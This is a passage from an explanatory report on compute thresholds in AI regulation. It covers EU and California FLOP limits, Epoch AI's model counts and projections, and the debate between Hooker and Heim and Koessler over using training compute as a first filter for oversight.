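The lowest rate is close to the combined gain from data and model recipes in small experiments, 3x is typical of the statistical studies, and 10x is Ho's best guess including post-training. Catch-up progress is the relevant rate here, and it may be even faster.

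Some models have already stayed under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in this way. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with an ECI score of 126. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 scored about the same with some 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the model might be above the threshold, but it would still have used far less compute than Grok 4.

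The Commission can change the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year from 2027. It isn't obvious whether the thresholds should be raised or lowered. A threshold has to fall as methods improve if it is to keep covering the same capability, but it has to rise with the largest developers' training runs if it is to keep covering only those few companies.

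### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but might be above it. The list counts all fine-tuned versions of a model as one. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Adding Grok 4 brings the total to three, and outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 would bring it to five. Undisclosed models could raise it further.

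Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10, 30 or 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, depending on the scenario. The known count so far is closer to the lowest scenario, in which spending on the largest training runs levels off once the clusters already under construction are finished. By 2030, the projections rise to 61, 235 and 528 models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold.

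A threshold set relative to the largest run would cover far fewer models. In a typical past year, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest one, and the middle scenario has 11 such models in 2030. But a relative threshold would exempt models that remain dangerous after better ones appear.

### Whether to use compute thresholds at all

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that fixed thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that small models increasingly outperform larger ones. Training compute also leaves out much of the improvement that comes from better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning. She finds no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. If governments use compute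 anyway, she recommends thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a limited use of compute thresholds. Compute is correlated with capability, can be measured cheaply, and is roughly known before training begins, whereas benchmarks can be run only once there is a model to test. They propose using a threshold as a first filter to decide which developers must notify the government and evaluate their models, and then using those evaluations to decide what precautions each model needs.

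Much of Hooker's argument is against relying on compute alone, which Heim and Koessler also reject. They still disagree about how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss as a first filter. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5, the most capable model of August 2025, used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put it below California's threshold, while the weaker Grok 4 was well above it. The EU's lower threshold would have covered both, but probably not Kimi K2.5 five months later.

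These cases favour a low threshold with light duties, which would put little burden on the developer of a harmless model included by mistake. They also show that a filter can identify the first developers to reach a capability even if it doesn't stop others from reaching it later. AISI treats the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, during which only closed models with safeguards have the newest capabilities. It measured this lag at four to seven months in cybersecurity.
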